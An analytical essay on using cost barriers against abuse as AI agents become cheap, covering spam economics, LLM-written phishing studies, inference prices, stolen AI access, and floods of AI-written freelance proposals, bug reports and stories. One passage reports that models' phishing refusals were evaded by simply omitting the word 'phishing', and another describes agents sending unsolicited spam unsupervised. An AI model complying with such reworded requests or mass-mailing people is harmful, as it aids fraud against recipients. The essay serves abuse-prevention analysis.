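# Cost barriers against abuse when AI agents are cheap and numerous

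## How raising the cost of an action deters abuse

A cost barrier is a defence that leaves an action open to everyone but requires the actor to give up something each time, whether money, computation, time, or an identity that is hard to replace. Examples include postage, court filing fees, and CAPTCHAs, the small puzzles that many websites set before a visitor may open an account. Such barriers limit the quantity of abuse, though they do not stop a determined person from sending one unwanted letter. The burden grows with the number of actions, so it falls far more heavily on someone who needs ten million messages to find one customer than on someone writing to a friend.

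Organisations have also relied on barriers that nobody designed. A persuasive complaint, a bug report or a research paper used to take a person hours to produce, which kept the numbers manageable. AI agents, which are language models that use a browser or other tools to carry out a task over many steps, remove much of that effort. Narayanan lists fifty cases in *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, including cold emails, patent applications, insurance claims and peer review.

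By autumn 2026, the people who handle papers, security reports and requests for public services were struggling with the volume. Gault (2026) reported that arXiv, the server where many scientists post papers before review, had begun to limit submissions after they doubled in two years. Ellis (2026), in *Needle problem?*, writes that useful and useless reports of security flaws both rose about tenfold. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, collected 84 surges in demand for public services that officials or reputable outside sources attribute to AI, though their method cannot show that AI caused them.

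On a platform called iLands, people set up agents that are supposed to earn the money for their own tokens, the units of text by which providers bill for the use of a model. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) describes agents that emailed journalists, lawyers and academics with unsolicited offers of services, such as checking an article's facts for $20. Jeff Sebo, a New York University professor who studies AI consciousness and welfare, counted about forty such emails in a week. The agents seem to have made very few sales.

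### The break-even price

Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds, *v* what a success is worth to the abuser, and *c* the cost of one attempt. Abuse pays as long as

$$p \times v > c$$

An abuser breaks even when *c*, the cost of one more attempt, equals *p* × *v*. If *c* is higher, each further attempt loses money. The cost of tools affects whether the abuser starts at all, but once that money is spent, it doesn't affect whether to send the next message.

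Spam is one of the few kinds of abuse for which researchers have measured these quantities directly. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured them from inside a working spam operation. The Storm botnet, a network of computers that criminals had hijacked with malware, passed its orders through relay machines, and the researchers ran eight of the relays. They rewrote the orders in transit so that links in the spam led to harmless copies of the advertised sites. One campaign sold pharmacy products, and another posed as an electronic postcard to get readers to install Storm.

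| Stage | Pharmacy campaign | Postcard campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Messages addressed | 347,590,389 | 83,655,479 |
| Messages that mail servers accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 21,100,000 |
| Visits to the site by people | 10,522 | 3,827 |
| Purchase attempts or installations | 28 | 316 |

The 28 buyers' baskets totalled $2,731.88, about $98 each. One message in 12.4 million led to a sale, so *p* × *v* comes to $7.86 in revenue per million messages, or less than a thousandth of a cent per message. Online pharmacies paid a commission of roughly 40 to 50 per cent to the people who brought in customers, so a spammer paid this way would earn under $4 per million messages. Hiring someone else to send spam cost just under $80 per million. At that price, the campaign would have cost more than $25,000 to send and generated about a tenth of that in sales revenue.

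Yet Storm kept sending spam. Kanich and colleagues infer that the botnet's owners ran the pharmacy campaign themselves, so each additional message cost them almost nothing. The researchers' relays handled only about 1.5% of the network, and scaling up to the whole network gives revenue of about $7,000 a day. The owners could make a decent profit at the same *p* and *v* that would have bankrupted a customer paying retail rates.

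These numbers are less precise than their decimals suggest. The copied site returned an error at checkout, so a "sale" means an attempt to buy. With only 28 of them, chance alone could put the true break-even price anywhere between about $5 and $11 per million. The researchers also caution strongly against applying their rates to other settings. Even on the same botnet, the postcard campaign succeeded almost fifty times as often, once in 265,000 messages.

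### Headroom

A charge of a thousandth of a cent per message, or $10 per million, would have cost the pharmacy campaign more than it took in. Someone who sends fifty emails a day would pay about 18 cents a year. This difference is headroom, or how far a barrier can rise against abusers before it stops legitimate users.

In theory, a small fee can deter bulk abuse that earns very little per attempt without turning away many honest users. This is harder when the prize is large. Suppose a false compensation claim is worth $5,000 and has a one-in-ten chance of success. Its break-even price is $500, and a $500 fee would turn away many people with honest claims of the same size. Schmitz and colleagues expect the greatest near-term risk of flooding at services like this, such as court claims and tax returns, where the money is attractive and complicated paperwork has so far held demand down. They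 note that fees are among the fastest remedies a government can deploy, but often make access less equal.

Whether a cost can deter abusers without burdening legitimate users also depends on whether it is charged in money or computation. A fee of a thousandth of a cent is the same for everyone, but someone using other people's machines pays nothing for a second of computation. For this reason, Laurie and Clayton concluded that computational puzzles would not stop email spam without also burdening legitimate senders.

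### Four kinds of cost

Some barriers consume resources without transferring them to anyone. A computational puzzle uses processor time, and a CAPTCHA takes a few seconds of attention. Honest users bear this loss in full every time they face the barrier.

A fee wastes less because it transfers money to the recipient, who can spend it on the staff who read the submissions. But honest users still pay the full fee, which is a heavier burden for poor users.

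A sender who puts down a deposit gets it back unless someone judges the action abusive, so a deposit can cost abusers far more than honest users if the judgments are accurate. If abuse is detected with probability *d* and the abuser then forfeits a share *f* of the stake *S*, the expected loss is *d* × *f* × *S*. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for governing economies of AI agents, assumes a detection probability of 0.805 and forfeiture of a third of the stake. For the expected loss to match the gain from cheating, the stake must then be about 3.8 times that gain. With certain detection and full forfeiture, the stake would only have to equal the gain. Honest users also lose money when the judge makes mistakes. If the judge wrongly condemns one honest action in a hundred, the same design costs an honest participant, on average, a little over 1% of the gain from cheating per action.

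The fourth kind of cost is the use of something scarce, such as an account in good standing, a phone number or a reputation. Ordinary use does not consume it, but an abuser loses it when the platform closes the account. Each attempt then costs the price of a replacement divided by the number of attempts made before the closure. At the pharmacy campaign's revenue per message, a spammer would have to send about 127,000 messages from a $1 account to earn back its price. How well this protects a platform depends entirely on how quickly it notices the abuse.

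### Amortisation and the Sybil attack

Amortisation, which means spreading one payment over many actions, is the most common way for a barrier to cost less than its designer intended. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) proposes that websites wanting to admit agents but keep out simple scripts set a reading-comprehension challenge that only the agents' language models can answer. A client could use a model to answer one challenge and then switch to a script, so that it pays once for thousands of requests. Xu and Li therefore want each pass to expire and to have a limit on reuse. Tighter limits also mean more challenges for ordinary agents, which reduces headroom.

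Attackers can also spread a cost across several identities. If a phone number costs *K* and can verify *m* accounts, each of which costs a further *s*, sharing the number lowers the cost per account from *K* + *s* to *K*/*m* + *s*. In *Identity Amortization*, Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) applied this reasoning to published prices for phone verification and found that estimates which assume one number per account overstate the attacker's cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. They cite earlier work on Google accounts in which 58% of the abusive accounts used phone numbers shared by five or more accounts. *Human Challenge Oracle* (2026) applies the same reasoning to computation. Hardware that solves puzzles for one identity can be reused for the next, so each additional identity costs almost nothing. This slightly overstates the saving, since each puzzle still uses electricity, but it holds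 where the hardware is the main expense.

In a Sybil attack, one actor poses as many. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur asked whether computers on a network with no central authority could establish that two identities belong to different parties. One method is to give every identity a task that takes up most of a machine's capacity, but Douceur proved two limits on it. The task has to be easy enough for the weakest honest machine, so an attacker with a thousand times that machine's resources can present a thousand identities. And unless all identities face the task at the same time, even a weak attacker can present any number of them by completing the tasks one after another. Douceur concluded that, in practice, only a central authority that vouches for identities can rule out the attack.

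Deterring abuse is a weaker goal than the one Douceur considered, which was to hold each participant to a single identity. A platform that wants to limit spam can tolerate one person holding fifty accounts, as long as the fifty-first costs more than it will earn. Douceur's first limit is that an attacker with more resources than the weakest legitimate participant can present several identities at once, and the second is that an attacker can reuse the same resources to create more identities over time. Neither limit rules out a useful price per identity, though both mean that a rich attacker can buy as many as the budget allows. That may be fatal for a vote or a poll, where influence depends on the number of identities.

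### When a cost deters

A cost barrier deters abuse when it meets three conditions. The cost must apply to each attempt, not once to a whole batch. It must exceed the abuser's expected gain while staying tolerable to everyone else. It must also fall on whoever decides whether the attempts continue.

Whoever decides to send a message may not be the one who pays for it. The owners of the Storm botnet decided how much spam to send, while the owners of the hijacked computers paid for the electricity. AI agents can separate the decision from the payment in a new way. iLands' founder, Kaixin Tang, said that a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration behind these emails". If so, no person weighed the price of a message against its likely return. The agents kept sending emails despite finding almost no buyers, which is hard to explain unless sending cost next to nothing or the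 people paying for it were not monitoring their spending. A charge on an agent's actions changes what the agent does only if its instructions or budget make the charge count. Otherwise, the charge can deter abuse only through the operator, the person or organisation that runs the agent and pays for it, who may not notice the charge until the bill arrives. An exhausted budget will still stop an agent, but only after it has sent the messages.

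AI also changes both sides of the inequality, by lowering the cost of an attempt and sometimes raising its chance of success. Suppose a speculative bug report has a one-in-fifty chance of a $2,000 reward, so its expected value is $40. If writing it takes two hours that the sender values at $30 each, nobody sends it and the programme needs no barrier. If an agent writes it for 50 cents, the programme needs a charge of $39.50 to remove the expected profit. If the agent also writes well enough to double the chance of a reward, the charge has to be $79.50. In general, the barrier must cover the difference between the expected reward, *p* × *v*, and what the attempt already costs. An expert with an even chance of the reward would gladly put up $80, but a beginner with a real finding and no savings might not.

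There is evidence that AI agents raise *p* as well as lower *c*. Romance-baiting scams, in which the scammer builds an online relationship over weeks and then asks for money, have depended on trafficked or coerced workers who each maintain dozens of conversations. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) compared a language-model agent with human operators at building this kind of trust. Participants trusted the agent more, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the humans. Doing what a study partner asks is very different from sending one's savings to a stranger, so the ratio of about 2.6 should not be used directly to estimate losses. Still, the same technology replaces the labour that made up most of the cost and improves the odds of each attempt.

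Honest users also weigh costs against benefits. Schmitz and colleagues model a citizen's request to a government office much as spam researchers model a message, assuming that people apply when the benefit they expect exceeds the effort of applying. When Boston introduced an app for requesting municipal services, well before language models, reports rose by 33%. Agents reduce the effort further, and they can also increase what an applicant receives by gathering every relevant document. Much of the new volume therefore comes from people asking for things they are entitled to, and a charge large enough to deter speculative requests also falls on them. The time the agent saves them on paperwork can offset the charge, but it doesn't give them money to pay it.

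## What an agent's attempt costs and how that cost is changing

Suppose someone runs an agent that posts fake reviews on a shopping site. Each review requires inference, the computation a language model performs to read pages and write text. The agent also needs access to the site, which means an account and a network address that the site does not block. It may have to pass a barrier, such as a CAPTCHA or a fee. Finally, the operator risks punishment, such as losing a deposit or facing a lawsuit. The cost of one attempt is the sum:

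$$c = c_{\text{inference}} + c_{\text{access}} + c_{\text{barrier}} + d \times L$$

Here *d* is the chance that someone catches the attempt and *L* is what the operator then loses. Cheaper AI directly reduces only the first term. The other terms depend mostly on the prices of accounts and addresses, how the site designs its barrier, and how often it catches people.

### How fast inference is getting cheaper

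The cost of a run is the number of tokens it uses multiplied by the price per token. The price per token alone is a poor guide to cost, because a newer model may do the same work with fewer tokens, or may reason at length and use many more. The price of a fixed level of ability, such as a given score on a test, is a more useful measure.

In 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that the token price of matching a given test score was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score. Matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions became 40 times cheaper each year. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives a much lower estimate, very roughly 5 to 10 times a year, partly because the earlier figure did not account for models that reason at length. For example, to solve about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of hard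 mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a similar range by multiplying the number of tokens each model used on a test by the token price at the time. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell about 5-fold a year on graduate-level science questions and 12-fold a year on competition mathematics. Their third test, fixing bugs in real software, is the closest to what an agent does, but it had only 13 data points, and the 90% confidence interval runs from a 32-fold yearly fall to a rise of almost 50%.

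How fast prices fall also depends on how much ability a task needs. On the science test, Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year at the highest performance level but only 1.7-fold at the lowest. Writing a spam message does not take a strong model, so its inference cost was already small and has probably been falling slowly. Prices have fallen steeply for harder work that only expensive models could do a year or two earlier, such as drafting a convincing legal claim.

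Prices kept falling in 2026. Epoch AI estimated a 13-fold drop over the year to September. Phillips (2026) reports in *The AI boom has a new complication* that one index of what customers pay fell from $2.07 per million tokens in late May to below $1 in October. Some of that drop came from customers switching to cheaper models and from discounts on text a provider has already processed and stored, so it overstates how much cheaper any single model became.

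Part of the fall may be temporary. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributes some of the fall to a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, and notes that rents for GPUs, the chips that run the models, rose during the year. An abuser who rents chips to run a freely downloadable model doesn't benefit from the price war and pays the higher rent. Savings from better algorithms should last longer. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that these improvements cut the cost to about a third each year, after allowing for cheaper hardware and competition.

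### What a complete run costs

An agent uses far more tokens than a chatbot because it calls the model again at every step, often resending much of what it has already read. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of an industry talk, puts a typical agent task at 20 to 100 turns. Estimates of total token use vary widely. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Coding Agents Drive Up Token Costs* (2026) estimates that a coding task uses 10 to 50 times as many tokens as a simple chat prompt. Nexithon Technologies' *AI Agents Broke the Token Bill* (2026) cites a figure of about 1,000 times, and reports that the same task can use 30 times as many tokens on one run as on another. Without a spending limit, an operator who budgets for the average may therefore get some very large bills.

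The cost of an attempt also depends heavily on the model. According to CodeReport Global's *LLM API Prices Fell 80%* (2026), OpenAI charged $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Luna in October 2026, while Anthropic charged $4 and $20 for Claude Opus 5.5. A run that reads 400,000 tokens and writes 10,000 would cost about 9 cents with Luna and $1.80 with Opus, before any discount for repeated text. Before OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% in July, the same run would have cost 46 cents with Luna.

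Researchers have measured the cost of some complete runs. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that searched the web for information about a person, compiled a profile, and wrote a phishing email, a message meant to trick that person into clicking a harmful link. Each email cost about 4 cents in model fees. Nexithon Technologies describes a study in which changing only the software around six models reduced the cost of a task from 21 cents to 12. At the other extreme, Gundlach and colleagues note that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

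An agent that fails half the time costs twice as much per success as it does per run, so the model with the cheapest runs is not always the cheapest to use.

The best available performance has been getting more expensive, even as older abilities become cheap. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whichever model held the record on a test rose by 3 to 18 times a year, because each improvement took much more computation. This expense protects some targets for a while. Epoch AI gives the example of a job that costs $50,000 with the first model able to do it. If prices fell tenfold each year, the same job would cost $500 two years later. Price declines could slow, since very small models may never make good agents, and small models that learn by imitating larger ones tend to do better on tests than their general ability would suggest.

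### The floor under the cost of an attempt

Take an attempt that costs 10 cents, of which 8 cents is inference and 2 cents is everything else.

| Fall in inference price | Inference | Other costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 cents | 2 cents | 10 cents |
| Tenfold | 0.8 cents | 2 cents | 2.8 cents |
| Hundredfold | 0.08 cents | 2 cents | 2.08 cents |

The first tenfold fall in the cost of inference saves 7.2 cents, and the second saves 0.72 cents. If inference is a share *s* of the original cost, even free inference would reduce the total only by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*), which is 5 here.

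The cost of the emails that Heiding and colleagues sent happens to split in the same proportions. Spam filters tend to block an internet domain that sends too much mail, so an attacker has to keep buying new ones. At about $1 per domain and 100 emails from each, domains add 1 cent per email to the 4 cents of inference. Inference seems to be a much smaller share of the cost in ordinary business use. Nexithon Technologies cites a McKinsey estimate that tokens account for 20 to 25% of the variable cost of running an agent. At 25%, a hundredfold fall in token prices would reduce that cost by only about a quarter. A business probably also pays for checks and safeguards that an abuser would skip.

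As inference gets cheaper, a barrier of a given size makes up a larger share of an attempt's total cost. A 1-cent barrier raises the cost of the 10-cent attempt by 10%, but after a hundredfold fall in inference prices, it raises the cost by 48%. That may still not be enough to make the attempt unprofitable. If an attempt earns 5 cents on average, it loses money at a cost of 10 cents but makes money at 2.8 cents, so the site would have to add at least 2.2 cents to make it unprofitable again.

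The other 2 cents can fall too. If a model can solve CAPTCHAs itself, the operator pays for a few more tokens instead of a solving service. An operator who keeps accounts alive longer also spreads the price of each account over more attempts. Abusers can also spend the savings on making each attempt more likely to succeed.

### How personalised phishing raises the break-even price

Heiding and colleagues tested their emails on 101 people, whom they recruited mainly through universities and told to expect targeted marketing. They randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of email. An ordinary phishing message got 12% of people to click, and one written by human experts got 54%. The agent's personalised emails also got 54%, or 56% when a person checked and corrected them. Each group had only about 25 people, so the agent's true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 73%. The experiment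 can't establish that the agent is as good as an expert, but the agent clearly did better than ordinary phishing.

To estimate earnings, the researchers assumed that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payout, the median rate at which legitimate marketing turns visitors into customers, and used an industry estimate of $136 per payout. That makes a click worth about $3.20. The break-even price per email is then 37 cents for ordinary phishing and $1.72 for phishing by the agent, so about 4 cents of inference raises the break-even price by $1.35.

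Labour adds considerably to this cost. The researchers' profit estimates include one minute of the attacker's time for each automated email. At the average American wage, that minute costs 58 cents, more than ten times the combined cost of the model and the domain. At the average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour, it costs 9 cents. They also value the 260 hours it took to build such a tool at $16,120. An attacker paying Russian wages would have to target about 10,000 people to recover that investment.

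Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a much larger experiment at a German university with 7,741 employees. Given only an email address, their system searched for it on Google and downloaded the first five results. It then used small models on the researchers' own hardware to write a profile, choose a plausible sender and compose the email. Preparing 4,010 emails took about 50 hours on one GPU, which would cost about $100 at a rental price of $2 an hour. The searches cost another $20, for a total of 3 cents per email.

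The table combines the click rates with the same assumed value of $3.20 per click. A researcher spent seven minutes on each email personalised by hand, and the table prices that time at the average Russian wage.

| Type of email | Click rate | Break-even price | Cost of writing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a model | 3.7% | $0.12 | close to zero |
| Generic, written by a person | 4.1% | $0.13 | close to zero |
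| Personalised by models | 10.0% | $0.32 | $0.03 |
| Personalised by a person | 24.2% | $0.77 | $0.64 |

The skilled person's emails were more than twice as persuasive as the models', but after costs the models' emails would earn 29 cents each, compared with 13 cents for the person's. At American wages, each email personalised by hand would cost about $4 and lose money. It therefore makes sense for attackers to personalise emails more than before.

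The comparison with generic emails may overstate the effect of personalisation. Czybik and colleagues could personalise emails only for people with information online, and most of the generic emails went to people without any, who may click less. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people who had information online, in six groups whose click rates ranged from 3.3% to 7.6% and averaged just under 6%. Personalisation raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.7 over that average, compared with the 2.74 that the researchers report. Even at the lower factor, personalisation would add about 13 cents to the break-even price at a cost of 3 cents.

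Other features of the experiment probably lowered the click rates. The university had trained its staff to recognise phishing and had warned them that a test was coming, and larger commercial models produced better profiles in a small trial. On the other hand, the researchers arranged for their emails to bypass the spam filter. This may have made little difference, since the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails in a separate test, although they note that a filter could have learned to recognise the sender names they reused.

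The dollar amounts are much less certain than the click rates. Spam from the Storm botnet earned $7.86 per million messages, while 32 cents per email would be $320,000 per million. Much of this gap arises because the Storm figure is based on actual attempts to buy something, in a campaign where most messages never reached an inbox, while the 32 cents is a click rate multiplied by two assumed numbers. If a click on a phishing link were worth a tenth of the assumed amount, the break-even price of the models' emails would be 3.2 cents, barely more than the cost of writing them. A charge of even a cent per email would then make them unprofitable.

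Model providers try to raise the cost of phishing by training their models to refuse to help, but these refusals have been easy to get around. Heiding and colleagues found that most models refused to write a "phishing email" but complied when the request just said "email". *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) describes a test in which Meta's chatbot wrote a phishing email even though the request openly stated its malicious purpose, and some of the 108 older volunteers in the test clicked on the email's link. An abuser can also avoid providers by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best of these only six to seven months behind closed models in cyber capabilities.

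Cheaper and more persuasive attacks have not yet led to an obvious increase in victims. The share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident did not detectably rise between polls that Epoch AI conducted with Ipsos in June and September 2026. But three months is a short period, and such polls could miss a small increase.

### Stolen accounts and computing power

Some abusers pay nothing for inference because they use someone else's account, a practice security companies call LLMjacking. Shivam (2026), in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, reports a case from the security company CrowdStrike in which attackers with stolen corporate access made nearly 200,000 requests to AI services in two minutes.

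One source of such access is malware on ordinary computers. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* analyses data that appeared on the messaging service Telegram in August 2026 and had been stolen from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. The data included thousands of session tokens that still worked. Session tokens are pieces of data that keep a user logged in, and are unrelated to a language model's tokens. A thief who copies one into another browser can enter the account without a password or a second login step.

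Thieves also sell stolen access. Sysdig, another security company, traced hijacked model access and computing power to an underground marketplace on Telegram and Discord. Rescana reports prices as low as $30 per account. If a $30 account allowed 200,000 requests before its owner noticed, each request would cost about 0.015 cents. If the owner's spending limit cut off the account after 100 requests, each would cost 30 cents, and paying the provider might have been cheaper. Thieves who use stolen access themselves give up the money they could have made by selling it, so their inference is not entirely free either.

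Theft on its own removes only the inference cost. In the 10-cent example, an abuser with free inference still pays 2 cents per attempt, almost the same as a paying customer after a hundredfold fall in inference prices. If the phishing system that Czybik and colleagues built ran on a hijacked GPU, the cost per email would fall from 3 cents to the half-cent they spent on web searches, plus whatever the attacker paid for domains. As with the Storm botnet, someone else pays for the inference, so making an agent use more tokens would not deter such an abuser. A deposit or a charge for each new account would still add to the abuser's costs, unless the abuser could pay with stolen money too.

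## Effort as an unplanned barrier in applications, reports and submissions

Magazines, employers and software projects rarely charge for submissions. They seldom needed to, because the effort of writing kept the numbers down. That effort was also evidence that the sender was competent or serious. When a language model can do the writing for a few cents, readers lose both that evidence and their protection against too many submissions.

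### Spence's signalling model

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how a costly action can reveal a quality that nobody can observe directly. The action has to be cheaper for people who have the quality than for people who don't. Suppose someone who has found a real flaw in a program needs $30 worth of time to describe it, while someone who has found nothing needs $240 worth of time to invent a convincing one. If being believed is worth $100 to either of them, only the first will write. In general, the signal separates the two when

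$$c_{\text{genuine}} < B < c_{\text{bluff}}$$

where *B* is what a sender gains from being believed.

AI can break this barrier in two ways. If it makes both reports ten times cheaper, they cost $3 and $24, and both people write. The reader could fix that by demanding ten times as much work. But if AI brings both costs down to the same $1, asking for more writing doesn't help, because a bluffer can supply it just as cheaply. The reader then has to ask for something that a bluffer still finds harder to supply. For a bug report, this could be a reproducer, a script that triggers the flaw on the maintainers' own machines.

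### Mowshowitz's levels of friction

In *Levels of Friction*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) ranks actions by how hard they are to do in practice. Level 0 actions happen by default or with heavy subsidy. Level 1 actions are legal and easy, and level 2 actions are available but annoying. Level 3 actions are illegal or tricky enough to risk real trouble. Society tries hard to stop level 4 actions, which include murder, and harder still to stop level 5 actions, which include terrorism. Level 6 actions are physically impossible.

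Small moves along this scale can change behaviour a great deal, even when the law barely changes. Mowshowitz's main example is sports betting in the United States. It went from level 2 to level 1 when it became available on phones and advertisers began to promote it everywhere, and participation rose sharply.

Mowshowitz argues that current AI moves many tasks from level 2 to level 1 or even level 0. This is often welcome, since most paperwork is a waste of time. It causes problems where the friction was "load bearing", for example because it rationed something scarce, protected a generous offer from exploitation, or served as a costly signal. Asking for a refund is such a nuisance that most people who do it have a genuine complaint. Filing a lawsuit is similarly slow and expensive, and Mowshowitz argues that the courts might be overwhelmed if AI handled the filings. AI would also make it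 cheaper to defend a case, but he expects this to solve only part of the problem.

Mowshowitz also argues that relative friction matters, meaning how hard an action is compared with the alternatives. AI saves the most effort for people who are willing to let it lie, since a dishonest applicant needs only the letter and not the experience it describes. This is the second of the two ways a signal can fail. He proposes adding friction deliberately, preferably as a payment.

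The essay supports its argument with examples rather than measurements. Economists have tested part of that argument in the freelance market.

### Cover letters on a freelance platform

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and workers reply with a price and a short written proposal. Its data cover about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250 and 2.7 million applications, from January 2021 to July 2024. The paper compares the periods before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In April 2023 the platform introduced its own tool for writing proposals, and the data show which applications used it.

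To measure how well each proposal fitted the job, the researchers had a language model grade it on nine criteria. Five of these, such as whether the worker had clearly read the post, concerned tailoring and counted double. A proposal that was nearly identical to another by the same worker got no credit for tailoring. The researchers measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on the job post and the application.

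| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Average time spent on an application | 88 seconds | 65 seconds |
| Average proposal score, out of 18 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Value to employers of a much better proposal | $26 | $11 to $15 |

The time, score and value figures in the right-hand column come from jobs posted after late March 2024. A "much better" proposal has a score one standard deviation higher, and its value is the price cut that would improve a worker's chances by the same amount. Scores also became more spread out, so a standard deviation covered more points and the value per point fell further, from about $9 to around $3.

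Before ChatGPT, proposals that workers spent longer on got higher scores, even when compared only with the same worker's other proposals. Effort also predicted whether the worker would finish the job and earn a five-star rating. Among proposals that used the platform's AI tool, those that took less time tended to score higher. Scores no longer predicted whether a hired worker would do the job well.

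The effort was informative even though the average worker had spent less than a minute and a half on an application, so even a tiny barrier can be useful to an employer.

To estimate the effect on hiring, Galdin and Silbert fitted a model to data from before ChatGPT and then removed the proposals. Employers in the model then hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Ratings and work history were a poor substitute for proposals, explaining only about 3% of the variation in the ability that proposals had revealed. More able workers also tended to need higher pay, which put them at a disadvantage when employers had to choose mainly on price. Wages fell by 5%, and employers gained very slightly because lower wages more than made up for worse hires. The market as a whole lost about 1% of its value.

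These estimates describe a market in which proposals contain no useful information. In the real data, proposals still had some value in mid-2024, so the effect by then was probably smaller. The evidence for the fall in their value is stronger than the evidence for the hiring figures because it comes directly from employers' choices, although better AI may also have changed which coding jobs people posted and who applied for them.

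The higher volume also cut each application's chance of winning a job by 55%, so a worker had to send more than twice as many to have the same prospects. Even people who would rather write their own proposals therefore have a reason to automate them.

### Security reports to curl

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates in *The pressure* (2026) that it has perhaps thirty billion installations. In April 2019 the project began paying people who reported security flaws, and by January 2026 they had received more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or about $1,150 each. At that price, someone with a one-in-a-hundred chance of being right could expect $11.50 per report.

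In 2025 the number of reports more than doubled, and the share that described a real vulnerability fell from somewhat more than 15% in earlier years to below 5%. Many of the reports were what Stenberg calls AI slop, long and plausible accounts of problems that did not exist. Maintainers could spend a long time disproving them.

The project first tried to deter bad reports. It asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but according to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. It banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked a little better but did not end the bad reports. Stenberg also wanted to require a minimum reputation from reporters, but HackerOne, the platform that handled the reports, had no such setting. He rejected an entrance fee, partly because it would put off some people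 with real findings.

curl stopped paying for vulnerability reports on 31 January 2026. It also moved reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, and the number of reports dropped sharply. On 1 March it returned to HackerOne, still without paying. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that reports then arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, but the share that described real vulnerabilities recovered to 15 or 16%. By these figures, the project was confirming vulnerabilities at more than six times the 2025 rate. Almost every report seemed to involve AI.

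The evidence is mixed on whether ending the bounty improved the reports. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they were seeing the same trend, so better AI models are a likelier explanation for most of the improvement. The bounty doesn't fully explain the original flood either. According to HackerOne's figures, other open-source projects with bounties, such as Ruby and Node, had seen no meaningful increase in reports while curl's rose steeply. However, the drop in February came immediately after the payments stopped, although the change of platform may have caused some of it.

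Reporters earned recognition as well as money. A confirmed vulnerability gets a CVE number, a public identifier that security professionals use worldwide, and the reporter gets credit for finding it. One reporter disputed curl's refusal to issue a number for a bug that the project had already fixed, and the case took from February to June to resolve. If curl stopped issuing numbers for minor flaws, another organisation would issue them instead. But curl has gradually raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, which makes trivial findings less rewarding.

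By then, the maintainers were receiving a very large number of reports, most of them useful. For each one, they might have to check the claim, write a fix, work out when the flaw first appeared and publish an explanation. They refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026, which Stenberg thought was possibly their best decision in a long while. The pressure returned afterwards. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) announced a release for mid-October that would fix 22 flaws at once. Later that month, the project began asking people to report less serious flaws in public, where volunteers could help assess them. Stenberg explains how to take part in *Scrutinize our assessments*.

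In November, an automated scanner run by Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email, at the project's request. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that five were real vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, and four were worthless. These were good reports by the usual measure, but many described problems that no user had run into, and the maintainers spent days on them. A barrier that keeps out false reports would have let almost all of these through.

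### Stories sent to Clarkesworld

The science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld accepts stories from anyone. In 2023 it paid 12 cents a word for stories of 1,000 to 22,000 words (Willison, 2023), or $120 to $2,640 per story. It usually received about 1,100 submissions a month, according to Black Gate's *Flood of AI-Written Fiction Shuts Down Clarkesworld Submissions*. By noon on 20 February 2023, that month's submissions included 700 legitimate stories and 500 machine-written ones (NPR Illinois, *A sci-fi magazine has cut off submissions*, 2023). More than fifty submissions had arrived that morning, and the editor, Neil Clarke, stopped accepting new ones.

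None of the generated stories was close to good enough to publish, so the expected value of submitting one was roughly zero, but people sent them anyway. In *A Concerning Trend*, Clarke (2023) puts much of the blame on websites and video channels that promote writing as an easy way to earn money. Someone who believes that one generated story in a hundred will sell expects $4.80 from a 4,000-word story, and will keep submitting until rejections discourage them. Stenberg similarly said that many people who sent reports to curl really thought they had found something. A barrier has to exceed what senders believe they will earn, which may be far more than they actually earn.

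Clarke considered several ways of making it harder to submit AI-written stories. According to Axios' *Science fiction mag swamped by AI-penned stories* (2023), a submission fee would have kept out too many legitimate authors. He thought it impractical to accept only printed manuscripts. Commercial software for detecting AI text was unreliable and expensive.

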